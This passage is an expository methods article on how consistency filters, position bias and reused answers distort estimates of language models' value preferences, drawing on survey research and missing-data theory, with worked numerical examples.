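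With exactly two presentations, the formula becomes simpler. Every unstable item has one answer for each side, so it contributes exactly one half to the full average. It follows that

$$\text{filtered share} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{\text{share of all answers} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{r}$$

The filter divides the model's overall lean by the retention rate. In the ten-item example, a lean of 20 points above 50% and a retention rate of 60% give a filtered lean of 33 points, or 83%. The calculation also works in reverse. If a study reports that 90% of consistent items favour honesty and that half the items were consistent, then 70% of all answers favoured honesty. The calculation is valid only if each item is presented twice and items are excluded only by the filter, but it needs no assumption about independence or position bias.

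Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, applied the covariance formula to a different filter. Some researchers test whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer reflects how it reaches that answer, but only on questions the model answered correctly. To measure the filter's effect, Pan and Pan gave models multi-step arithmetic tasks at temperature 0. One prompt tested whether the model could solve the original task. A separate prompt changed one intermediate value, and the model passed if it reached the new correct answer, which a program calculated.

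ZhipuAI's GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original tasks and passed 507 of the edited versions, including 299 whose originals it had solved. Its pass rate on the edited tasks was therefore 50.7% overall, but 58.1% (299 of 515) among tasks whose originals it had solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gaps for three other models were 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and the intervals for the two smallest included zero. Two further models solved every original task, so the filter removed nothing and the gap was necessarily zero.

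Part of the gap arose because the filter favoured easier tasks. Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of steps that could be edited, and differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. They could not explain the rest. Their experiment covers only arithmetic, but one of the 18 earlier papers they reviewed used a filter much closer to those in value research, keeping only the cases where a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

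### Reused answers and reweighted items

Pan and Pan filtered on one prompt and scored another. With a consistency filter on preferences, the same answers usually determine both which items are kept and how preferences are scored, which adds a second source of bias. To separate the two, suppose *p* = 0.6 for half the items and 0.9 for the other half, always in favour of honesty, with two independent presentations of each item and no position bias. The model's average probability of choosing honesty is then 75%.

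The filter keeps 52% of the first group and 82% of the second, so items with stronger preferences make up 61% of the survivors instead of half. If the researcher presented the surviving items to the model again and counted every new answer, the model would choose honesty 78% of the time. The three extra points come from *reweighting*, the change in the mix of items caused by the filter. Scoring the original answers instead gives 87%. The other nine points come from *reuse* of the answers that were used to select the items, which are more one-sided than the model's usual answers to those items.

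| Estimate | Share for honesty |
|---|---|
| All items | 75% |
| Surviving items, new answers | 78% |
| Surviving items, original answers | 87% |

Reusing the same data is a form of what neuroscientists call *double dipping*, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using data first to choose what to analyse and then to draw conclusions. Keeping only the features of a brain scan that respond reliably is a close parallel. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* warns that this selection would inflate the accuracy of a classifier tested on the same scans, and that it would require separate data.

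Some conclusions remain valid despite double dipping. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket ban on using data twice, and quotes a definition from Kriegeskorte and colleagues that limits the problem to cases where the test statistic depends on the selection rule under the null hypothesis. If a model is exactly indifferent on every item, θ and 2θ are both zero, so the remaining items split evenly between the options, even with strong position bias. A test of whether the model has any preference therefore remains valid after filtering, although filtering distorts estimates of the preference's strength.

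To estimate the bias from using the same answers to filter and score, a researcher can collect fresh answers for the surviving items and score all of them, including those that disagree. The difference between the original and fresh scores is the estimate. At temperature 0, repeating the old prompts would mostly return the old answers, so the new prompts need different wording. Studies that already have several paraphrases of each item can filter on some and score the others without collecting more answers.

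However, collecting fresh answers does not undo the reweighting, which causes most of the exaggeration in some datasets. If a model prefers honesty 90% of the time on half the items and 40% of the time on the other half, the full average is 65%, the filtered share is 72%, and fresh answers to the kept items give 71%. Reusing the answers that selected the items adds little here because it raises the first group's share and lowers the second's. Real filters do favour strong preferences. All six models tested by Brocai and Becker were more consistent on pairs of texts that people rated far apart than on close pairs.

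With more than two presentations, reweighting can reverse the result. Suppose a model picks honesty with probability 0.6 on 85% of the items and with probability 0.1 on the other 15%. Over all items, it picks honesty 52.5% of the time. A filter that requires the same answer in all five presentations keeps 9% of the first group and 59% of the second, and the model favours honesty on 40% of the items kept. A two-presentation filter can't change which side is ahead, because it only divides the overall lean by the retention rate.

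### When the bias disappears

Filtering leaves the average unchanged if *M* and *C* are uncorrelated, which includes the case where every item survives. With two presentations, a zero correlation is rare. The filter divides the lean by the retention rate, so the filtered and unfiltered averages can match only if all items survive or the answers split evenly between the options. A stricter filter can also leave other averages unchanged if opposing distortions cancel. Even when the average is correct, the filter may still exaggerate the preference on each item. If the model chooses honesty 60% of the time on half the items and the other option 60% of the time on the rest, the overall figure stays at 50%, but filtering raises the apparent preference in each group to 69%.

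The theory of missing data, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, explains why it is risky to treat the items that pass the filter as a fair sample. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives precise definitions. Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of any pattern of gaps is unrelated to the data. They are *missing at random* if, given the values the researcher has, that chance doesn't depend on the missing values. Otherwise they are *missing not at random*. If the preference on a dropped item counts as the missing value, the data left by a consistency filter are normally missing not at random, because a preference near one half makes an item likely to be dropped.

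Researchers can sometimes correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of items that the filter tends to remove. This works if items of the same kind have the same average preference whether or not they pass the filter. Pan and Pan tried this with items grouped by the number of steps in a task, and it removed only 23% to 34% of GLM-5.3's gap. More data would not have removed the rest. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) explains that methods that assume only that data are missing at random converge on the same value whether or not the assumption is true. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) adds that Rubin's version of the assumption cannot be tested. Pollsters face this problem because they never learn what the people who refused would have said. A researcher who filters on consistency, however, already has the discarded answers and can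 calculate the gap directly.

The bias also disappears if the estimand covers only the stable items. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) is a reasonable example. The study scored models as judges by comparing their verdicts with those of a stronger reference model, and it dropped cases where the reference model was inconsistent. This filter raised the correlation between models' rankings as judges and as writers from 0.743 to 0.839 in one comparison and from 0.793 to 0.971 in another. The study attributes the increase to removing cases where the two responses were too similar or the reference model was guessing. Leaving those cases out suits the study's purpose because a guess is an unreliable reference answer, and every model is still scored on the same remaining cases.

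Passing an agreement filter once doesn't show that a model's preference on an item is stable. The dilemma with a 60% preference for honesty passes a two-presentation filter 52% of the time. If it passes and the researcher runs the test again, the model repeats its original verdict in both new presentations only about 30% of the time. A researcher who wants to describe stable preferences therefore has to define stability by the underlying probability, for example as making the same choice in at least 90% of presentations, and collect enough answers per item to check it.

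## What an unstable answer can mean

The effect of dropping an unstable item depends on why the model's answer changed. If the model misread one version of a dilemma, and misreads dilemmas about honesty no more often than others, dropping the item only makes the estimate slightly less precise. But if the answer changed because the model prefers honesty only slightly, dropping the item removes evidence that the preference is mild. A consistency filter drops the item in both cases, because it checks only whether the answers agree.

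The table lists six possible causes of an unstable answer. For each cause, it gives the pattern to expect when a researcher repeats one prompt many times, then swaps the options and repeats it again. It also gives a further test for each cause.

| Cause | Repeating one prompt | Swapping the options | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Even split, or always one letter | Same letters as before | A small improvement to one option settles the choice |
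| Weak preference overridden by position | Nearly always one letter | Same letter, slightly more or less often | Log-odds averaged over both orders lean one way |
| Sampling noise | Mixed answers, one option ahead | Same option ahead, by as much | More samples give a clear majority |
| Misreading | Mostly steady | Mostly steady | Clearer wording removes the conflict |
| Dependence on context | Steady | Steady | The choice follows a detail of the scenario |
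| No preference | Even split, or always one letter | Same letters as before | A small improvement to one option settles nothing |

One item can have several of these causes, which item response models try to estimate together.

### Noise, misreading and context

Repeating a prompt helps separate noise from position bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, pointed out that earlier studies had relied on a single judgment per prompt, so an apparent order effect could have been chance. They tested 12 language models that judge pairs of answers. Their *repetition stability* is the share of repeats of a prompt that give its most common verdict, averaged over prompts. Their *position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Among capable judges, position bias was more than random variation. Judges were more consistent when the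 two answers differed more in quality.

For a single item, the comparison between repeats and swaps has a neat form. Suppose a model picks honesty with probability *P*₁ when honesty comes first and *P*₂ when it comes second. Take the rate at which answers disagree across the two orders, and subtract the average rate at which repeats disagree within an order:

$$\big[P_1(1-P_2)+P_2(1-P_1)\big]-\big[P_1(1-P_1)+P_2(1-P_2)\big]=(P_1-P_2)^2$$

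In the earlier example of position bias, the model picked honesty 87% of the time when it came first and 25% when it came second. Two of its answers would disagree 68% of the time if the order was swapped between them and 30% of the time if it stayed the same, so the order accounts for the extra 38 points. At temperature 0, the repeats would again need slightly different wording.

People can have a preference and still answer inconsistently. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. If everyone leaned equally strongly towards one answer and answered independently each time, a 23% rate would mean that each person picked their favoured answer 87% of the time.

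Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such instability shows that people lack opinions or that researchers write bad questions. Jenke and King compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions and found no statistically significant difference in instability for any of them. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice itself. The comparison with language models is limited because researchers can often read a model's answer probabilities directly or turn off most of the sampling randomness, which they can't do with a person.

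Misreading usually affects only some versions of an item. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested handled paraphrases well but negations badly. If a model takes the same stance on the original, the paraphrases and a version that expresses the opposite without using "not", but fails to reverse its answer on the negated version, it most likely misread the "not". The researcher can then drop the negated version and keep the item.

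A changed answer can also be sensible. A model might go along with a lie that keeps a drug available to dying children but refuse to lie to spare a colleague embarrassment. If a researcher treats both stories as the same conflict between honesty and care, the item fails the filter even though the model is following a clear rule. People's answers depend on context too. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations on an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind at the time.

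A researcher can detect this kind of dependence by checking whether the answers repeat reliably within each story and whether the same detail changes the choice in new stories. It's better to report a separate estimate for each kind of story than to average them, because the average depends on how many stories of each kind the researcher happened to write.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

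The hardest causes to tell apart are the ones that make a model repeat its letter when the options change places. They were at the centre of a dispute over a well-known study. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving an OpenAI model's weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness, and asked for "A" or "B". In most experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1, and they combined the answers from both orders. They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which the utility of each outcome varies along a bell curve:

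$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models' answers fitted this pattern more closely, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such models have coherent value systems. One of their more alarming results was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

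Critics in online discussions objected that, in several comparisons, the order of the options affected the answer more than the options themselves did. They knew that the study averaged over both orders, but they worried that order effects this large meant the preferences were weak at best, and that the answers might come from shortcuts.

Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of *Utility Engineering* that a model forced to choose between options it values equally may always pick the same letter. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which is the right score for indifference.

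The best example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, regardless of the order of the options. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. On a few pairs where models had no confident preference, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Utilities fitted to order-averaged answers also predicted held-out comparisons much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

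The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers respond to what is on offer, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. In the earlier notation, θ is the model's preference in log-odds and *b* is the strength of its pull towards the first slot. A model that always gives its more probable letter will answer "A" in both orders whenever θ lies between −*b* and *b*. "Always A" therefore shows that the preference is smaller than the position bias, which can be true without exact indifference. The better predictions don't show indifference either, because averaging removes position effects from the data whether or not the model is indifferent.

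Economists have faced the same problem. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

Answer probabilities could separate the two readings. Suppose *b* is 4 and the model prefers the car with θ = 1, which is a 73% preference once position bias is removed. It will answer "A" 99.3% of the time when the car is option A and 95.3% of the time when the money is. An indifferent model with the same bias would answer "A" 98.2% of the time in either order. Ten samples per order are too few to see this difference, because the model that prefers the car would answer "A" all 20 times in 58% of such tests.

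Smaller steps in price would also help. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when comparing the car with $3,000 and again with $4,000, but reliably chose $4,000 over $3,000. It couldn't be indifferent between the car and both sums. Either position bias is hiding a preference in at least one of the comparisons, or the model has no settled way to weigh cars against money. The log-odds of choosing the car, averaged over both orders, should shift steadily as the price rises in the first case and barely move over that range in the second.

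A researcher can also let respondents express a tie. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most behaved roughly as if maximising a utility, typically with more than three indifferences among the goods. If GPT-4o mostly chose "equal" on the pairs where it otherwise repeats its letter, that would support Mazeika and colleagues, although offering models that option has its own problems.

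Scoring a pair with an unstable answer as half a win for each option is correct if the model is indifferent. If position bias is hiding a preference, this gives the preferred option a somewhat low score.

Half-scores are also fairly safe if the model has no settled preference and its forced answers favour neither option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines how well an algorithm learns someone's values when the person is forced to choose while undecided. Coin-flip answers did not bias the learned weights, but other ways of resolving indecision did. Even then, choices based on the biased weights lost on average no more than 2.6% of the typical range of utility.

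If a model always picks the option labeled A in hard cases, each option gets half the choices once a researcher averages over both orders. But a model might instead resolve hard cases by picking whichever option sounds more cautious. It would then give the same answer in both orders, pass the filter and appear to have a firm preference.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Many studies report a single bias score for a whole benchmark, which can make it hard to see how many items are unstable. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, analysed a common score of this kind. It measures how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters when every option has appeared equally often in every position. They proved that

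$$\text{bias score}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{positional skew}$$

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of answers each letter gets on the same items. The proof uses the fact that if a model chooses the same option as it moves through every position, the model picks each letter once, so only items that flip can make the totals uneven.

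The ten-item example, which has four unstable items, shows how the score can mislead. Suppose the model answers "A" in both orders on three of the unstable items and "B" in both orders on the fourth. It then answers "A" 12 times out of 20. The flip rate is 0.4, the skew is 0.25 and the score is 0.10. Another model might have two unstable items and answer "A" in both orders on each. Its flip rate is 0.2 and its skew is 0.5, so its score is also 0.10, but a consistency filter would remove half as many of its items. If the first model's four unstable items were split evenly between the letters, its score would be zero, but the filter would still remove 40% of the items.

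Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate tracked uncertainty, while the skew tracked the model's general preference for particular letters. When they compared an item that flipped with one that didn't, the flipped item had the smaller gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time for the median combination of model and benchmark.

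The usual remedies also affect the two factors differently. Correcting for a model's favourite letters reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate, so it would recover few of the items that a consistency filter drops. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but it raised the share of items with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 percentage points and accuracy by only 2.8.

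These benchmarks have correct answers, so a narrow gap between two options reflects doubt about a fact rather than a balance between two values. Ok and colleagues also do not claim that uncertainty causes the flips. Still, we would expect this pattern if consistency filters mostly remove close calls. Flips that came mainly from random misreadings would depend less on the gap.

### What goes into a yes or a no

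Swapping the order of the options doesn't reveal every bias. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of an action, then whether it opposes the action, and it says "no" both times. Its answers may be biased toward the word "no", toward the position where "no" appears, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, set out to measure these tendencies separately. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations.

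The experiment had three main parts:

1. Huang estimated each model's *stance* without a yes-or-no question. The model rated each of the two courses of action on numerical scales, under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The stance is the difference between the two average ratings, after rescaling.
2. Huang then combined "approve" and "oppose" questions with both printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A pull towards a slot changes direction when the printed order changes, while a pull towards a word stays the same. Half the sum of the biases in the two orders therefore gives the word effect, and half their difference gives the position effect.
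3. Finally, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. Any remaining tendency to affirm or reject is *verdict attachment*.

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, with almost no verdict attachment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had an overall bias of only −0.08, so it would have passed a standard check with reversed questions. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. It tended to affirm whatever the question asked, and a pull towards the word "no" probably hid this tendency in the yes–no format. With more reasoning, its overall bias stayed about the same while its verdict attachment fell to +0.22.

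Besides misreading, verdict attachment is another reason a model might fail a negation test.

Huang also examined where in the set of dilemmas the bias appears, with a model close to the one used earlier for position bias:

$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and *s* is how gradually its choices change as its stance changes. The form of the question made little difference when the ratings showed a clear stance, but a large difference near a tie. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' claim that order effects indicate nearly tied options, but the size of *m* also shows how far from a tie a model can be and still change its answer. Independent ratings of a car and of $3,000 would be a useful test of the "always A" example.

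A high retention rate can come from a robust model or from easy questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had little yes–no bias even though 17 of 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, so it seems hard to sway. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also had little overall bias, but only three dilemmas were close to a tie for it, and the fit suggests that it has two large biases that cancelled out. A consistency filter might keep most of Gemini's items in this study and far fewer in a study with closer dilemmas.

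Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had judge models from two families classify the responses. Both families found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. The stances in these responses correlated with the ratings at 0.87 in the median configuration. So in this set, an unstable yes or no rarely meant that the model couldn't commit to a decision. However, committing once is weaker evidence than committing repeatedly, and the models may have seen these well-known dilemmas in training.

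### What survey researchers learned from people

Health economists have also debated whether to discard awkward answers. They often use *discrete choice experiments*, in which people choose between options, such as treatments, that differ in features like cost. Some researchers deleted answers they considered irrational, such as choosing less of something good, and answers from people who seemed to decide on one feature alone. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argued that this can remove valid preferences, cause selection bias and weaken the statistical analysis. Random utility theory, which includes the Thurstonian model, may be able to accommodate such answers. Their article reviews theory and earlier evidence and reports no new experiment.

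Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, provided some evidence by asking people to think aloud as they chose. The standard tests classed some people as irrational even though their spoken reasons made sense. For example, some had assumed that a more expensive medical test would be a better one.

Deleting people who answer inconsistently doesn't always change the result. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a choice experiment with 161 responses, 77% of people gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Excluding those who didn't left the relative sizes of the estimates unchanged. The researchers kept all the responses anyway, partly because of the warnings against deletion.

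The analogy with language models is weakest for filters on option order. A high price can be a reason to expect quality, but being listed first is hardly ever a reason to choose honesty over care. The warning applies better to filters on wording or scenario, where a model may be responding to a real difference. Excluding inconsistent items also changes the set of questions, unlike excluding inconsistent people. In the medication study, everyone faced the same choices, so the people who remained still covered all of them.

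*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) examined a 1992 US survey that asked whether the government should see to it that Black and white children went to the same schools. The survey let people say they had no opinion, and 35.3% did. Berinsky suspected that some of them opposed the policy but didn't say so because their opposition might look racist.

To test this, Berinsky fitted a *selection model*, which estimates two equations together. One predicts whether a person gives an opinion, and the other whether that opinion is favourable. The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the two outcomes. If ρ is zero, these influences don't bias the result. Berinsky's estimate was 0.753, meaning that the unmeasured influences that made people more willing to answer also made them more likely to support the policy. Correcting for this lowered predicted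 support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

No one could verify that figure, so Berinsky applied the same method to a poll taken before New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which a Black candidate, David Dinkins, ran against a white one, Rudolph Giuliani. Dinkins got 51.2% of the two-party vote. The uncorrected model had predicted 55.3%, and the corrected one 51.8%.

The closest parallel in a language model is a refusal, if the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have taken a particular side. Unstable items are a looser parallel, since a model can change its answer without concealing anything. Berinsky also had to infer what the silent third thought, whereas the answers to unstable items are recorded.

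## Which questions are removed and how value rankings change

Since researchers have the answers to the unstable items, they can check whether a consistency filter removes close calls more often than strong preferences. Most of the evidence suggests that it does, but few studies of language models measure preference strength separately from the answers used to filter the items.

### Do close calls fail more often?

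The largest relevant dataset is Lee's, with 366,120 forced choices by eight models about values, evidence and sources. For each pair of values, Lee combined seven professional settings with three levels of severity and three time horizons, and had each model write and answer five dilemmas per combination. Lee checked agreement in four of the settings. There, requiring all five choices to match would remove 31% to 43% of the sets of five, depending on the model. Agreement was almost complete for universalism versus hedonism, and lowest for pairs such as universalism and security.

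Lee attributes the difference to motivational distance. In the theory behind the test, the ten values form a circle on which neighbours serve similar motives. But in Lee's ordering, universalism is four steps from security and only three from hedonism. Strength of preference fits the results better. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano chose security in 97.0% of its contests, universalism in 86.0% and hedonism in 8.7%, and all eight models had security and universalism in their top three. Two values that beat nearly all the others are likely to be closely matched against each other, although win rates pooled over nine opponents are only indirect evidence about one pairing.

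Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every set, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But with five answers and two options, at least three must agree, even if the answers are random.

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) measured a model's certainty separately from whether its answers flipped. They had Qwen3-8B classify 600 texts by choosing from a list of 20 labels, then shuffled the list. To measure certainty independently of label order, they also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label and converted the results into probabilities that sum to one.

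| Probability of the top label when asked about alone | Answers that changed after the shuffle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or higher | 7% |

The probability of the answer chosen from the list barely reflected this uncertainty. It averaged between 93% and 99.5% in every group, so a model's confidence in that answer is a poor way to identify which items are close calls.

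By their figures, dropping every answer that changed would cut the share of uncertain questions (those with a top probability below 0.9) from 24% to 18%. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the share would fall from 29% to 26%. These shifts are modest, but filtering on a single shuffle is lenient. The tasks also have correct answers, so the results show that models change their answers when unsure of a fact. This may not fully apply when models choose between two values.

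In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six scenarios, swapping the patients' sides and reordering their features. A person's *stability* on a scenario is the share of their answers that match their most common choice, so it can't fall below 50%. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on three scenarios where almost everyone agreed, and 85.8% to 87.9% on three that divided people. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six.

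A scenario that divides a group may still be an easy choice for each member. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and used it to score both patients. On the divisive scenarios, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart were more stable (correlation 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered less. In one uncontroversial scenario, the patients differed on five features, as many as in the divisive ones, but stability was still 99.0%.

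One weakness is that the scores came from the same answers as the stability figures. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this in a follow-up with 404 people. They estimated what mattered to each person from scenarios that weren't repeated, then used those estimates to predict how close a call each repeated scenario would be for that person. People changed their answers on 6% to 20% of repeats on average, and more often on the scenarios predicted to be close.

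In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) separated the data in a similar way for choices between lotteries. They estimated each person's utilities from 20 pairs of lotteries and tested consistency on 37 other pairs. People were again less consistent the closer they were to indifference. So in both studies, the link between closeness to indifference and inconsistency is not just a by-product of measuring both with the same answers.

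### Complexity and disagreement are different from closeness

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical dilemmas, seems to contradict this pattern. The study presented each of 50 cases to 12 models ten times at temperature 1. In every case, at least two of four values conflicted: patient autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. The study measured inconsistency with *entropy*, which is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when they split evenly.

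| Values involved | Cases | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.176 |

Models were, if anything, slightly more consistent on cases that involved more values, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The number of values measures how complex a case is, not how strongly those values favour one treatment over another. A case involving all four values can be easy if three of them clearly favour the same treatment, and a case involving only two can be a near tie.

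The models' answers also varied little between runs. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer to the typical case all ten times. Every run used the same prompt, which rarely reveals a close call if the model tends to repeat itself. In a separate test of three models, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same.

Chandak and colleagues also gave the cases to 25 physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models' inconsistency was almost unrelated to the physicians' disagreement, with an average correlation of −0.005. A researcher therefore can't predict which items a filter will remove from how controversial people find them. Removal depends on how close the choice is for the model being tested, which can differ between models.

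An even split in a model's answers doesn't always mean a mild preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that, across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single ranking did. A model could split its answers to an item evenly by applying one firm ranking half the time and the opposite firm ranking the other half. A consistency filter would remove that item just as it removes a near tie.

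### How filtering can reverse a preference

The reversal described earlier, in which a few strong preferences outweigh many mild ones, depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose a study has 100 dilemmas that set honesty against loyalty. The model picks honesty with probability 0.6 on 85 of them and with probability 0.05 on the other 15, which involve a relative's secret. Over all 100, it picks honesty 52% of the time.

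If the answers are independent and the filter keeps only items answered the same way in all five presentations, about 7 of the 85 mild items and about 12 of the 15 strong ones remain. Honesty wins on only 35% of the remaining items.

| Presentations that must agree | Items kept | Share for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100 | 52% |
| 2 | 58 | 53% |
| 3 | 37 | 50% |
| 4 | 25 | 43% |
| 5 | 19 | 35% |

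Each extra presentation removes nearly half of the remaining mild items but less than a tenth of the strong ones. With the same model and dilemmas, a researcher who used two presentations would report a slight preference for honesty, while one who used five would report a clear preference for loyalty.

If the researcher asked the 19 remaining questions again and counted every answer, only 27% would favor honesty, so reusing the original answers understates the reversal.

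A researcher who thinks strong preferences should count for more, which is a reasonable position, can openly weight items by strength instead of filtering them. Averaging the log-odds over all 100 dilemmas does this and gives the equivalent of a 48% preference for honesty. Loyalty is still slightly ahead, but by far less than in the filtered results. The filter also gives strong preferences more weight, but readers aren't told this, and the weights depend on how many presentations the researcher happened to use.

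### From one pair of values to a ranking

Filtering doesn't necessarily reorder a whole ranking. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes a model's choices exactly, every item for a given pair of values has the same probability, and answers are independent. Requiring *k* presentations to agree then raises the odds for each pair to the power *k*, so the gap between values *i* and *j* becomes

$$k\,(u_i-u_j)$$

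All the gaps grow by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The order can change only if items for the same pair differ in strength or direction, if choices don't follow a single ranking, or if so few contests remain after filtering that chance determines the order.

The filter can most distort the win rates of values whose contests are mostly close. Suppose two values each have 90 contests, and the filter keeps only those where all five answers agree. If one value wins each contest with probability 0.9, about 53 of its contests survive. If the other wins each with probability 0.55, only about 6 do. Now suppose that the second value's chance of winning is only 0.05 in 5 of its 90 contests. About 4 of those 5 survive, so 6% of its contests become 40% of those that remain, which lowers its win rate from 52% to 44%.

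Comparisons involving values at the top or bottom of a ranking are more lopsided, so the positions of those values should be more stable. The rankings Wasson and colleagues found for sets of choices without cycles partly fit this expectation. Violations of physical care usually ranked near the top, and violations of authority and loyalty were the two least serious in 20 of the 36 rankings. Most other principles varied more in rank, and sanctity appeared at both the top and the bottom.

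Mahajan and colleagues found that leaving out comparisons changed value rankings, although they left out neutral answers instead of inconsistent ones. They ranked 16 values for each model in two ways, by asking which of two values it preferred in the abstract and by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one option in both tests, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 means the same order. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when they let the model answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and excluded those answers.

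This supports removing weak comparisons, because the ones that remained better matched the model's choices in the dilemmas. But when Mahajan and colleagues also let models answer neutrally in the dilemmas and excluded those answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few decisive choices were left to rank the values reliably. Offering the extra answers also changed the prompts, so the exclusions may not fully explain either the rise or the fall in correlation.

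Very few removals can change a ranking when competitors have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a method that searches a leaderboard's data for the most influential comparisons, removes them and refits the Bradley–Terry model. This is a worst case because a consistency filter doesn't seek out the most damaging removals, but a filter can discard far more data, sometimes a third or more.

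### Checking what a filter removed

Readers with access to the raw answers can start by comparing retention rates across topics and value pairs. These rates can differ greatly even within one test. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports how often the order of the options changed a model's answer under two counterfactual settings of the same attribute. In all four models, one setting produced more inconsistent answers than the other. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 54.2% and 33.7% in the main set of conditions. The study's estimates use both settings symmetrically, so this difference does not bias them. However, a filter that removed pairs with order-dependent answers would have kept 46% of the pairs in one setting and 66% in the other.

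It is best to check a filter's effects on topics and value pairs together. Lee found that agreement tended to be lower for dilemmas about education, so a filter would remove a larger share of them than of other dilemmas. But when education dilemmas set self-direction against another value, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose self-direction 91.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% overall, and the filter would probably keep such one-sided contests. The filter could therefore reduce education's weight in the overall ranking while increasing its weight in the self-direction score.

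To compare the preference strength of kept and dropped items, a researcher needs answers that were not used for filtering, because every item that passes shows a 100% preference in the answers used to filter it. The researcher can filter on two of five presentations and estimate strength from the other three, or ask the model to rate each option separately. A plot of retention against strength will rise if the filter keeps strong preferences more often, and stay flat if items fail for reasons unrelated to strength, such as misreading.

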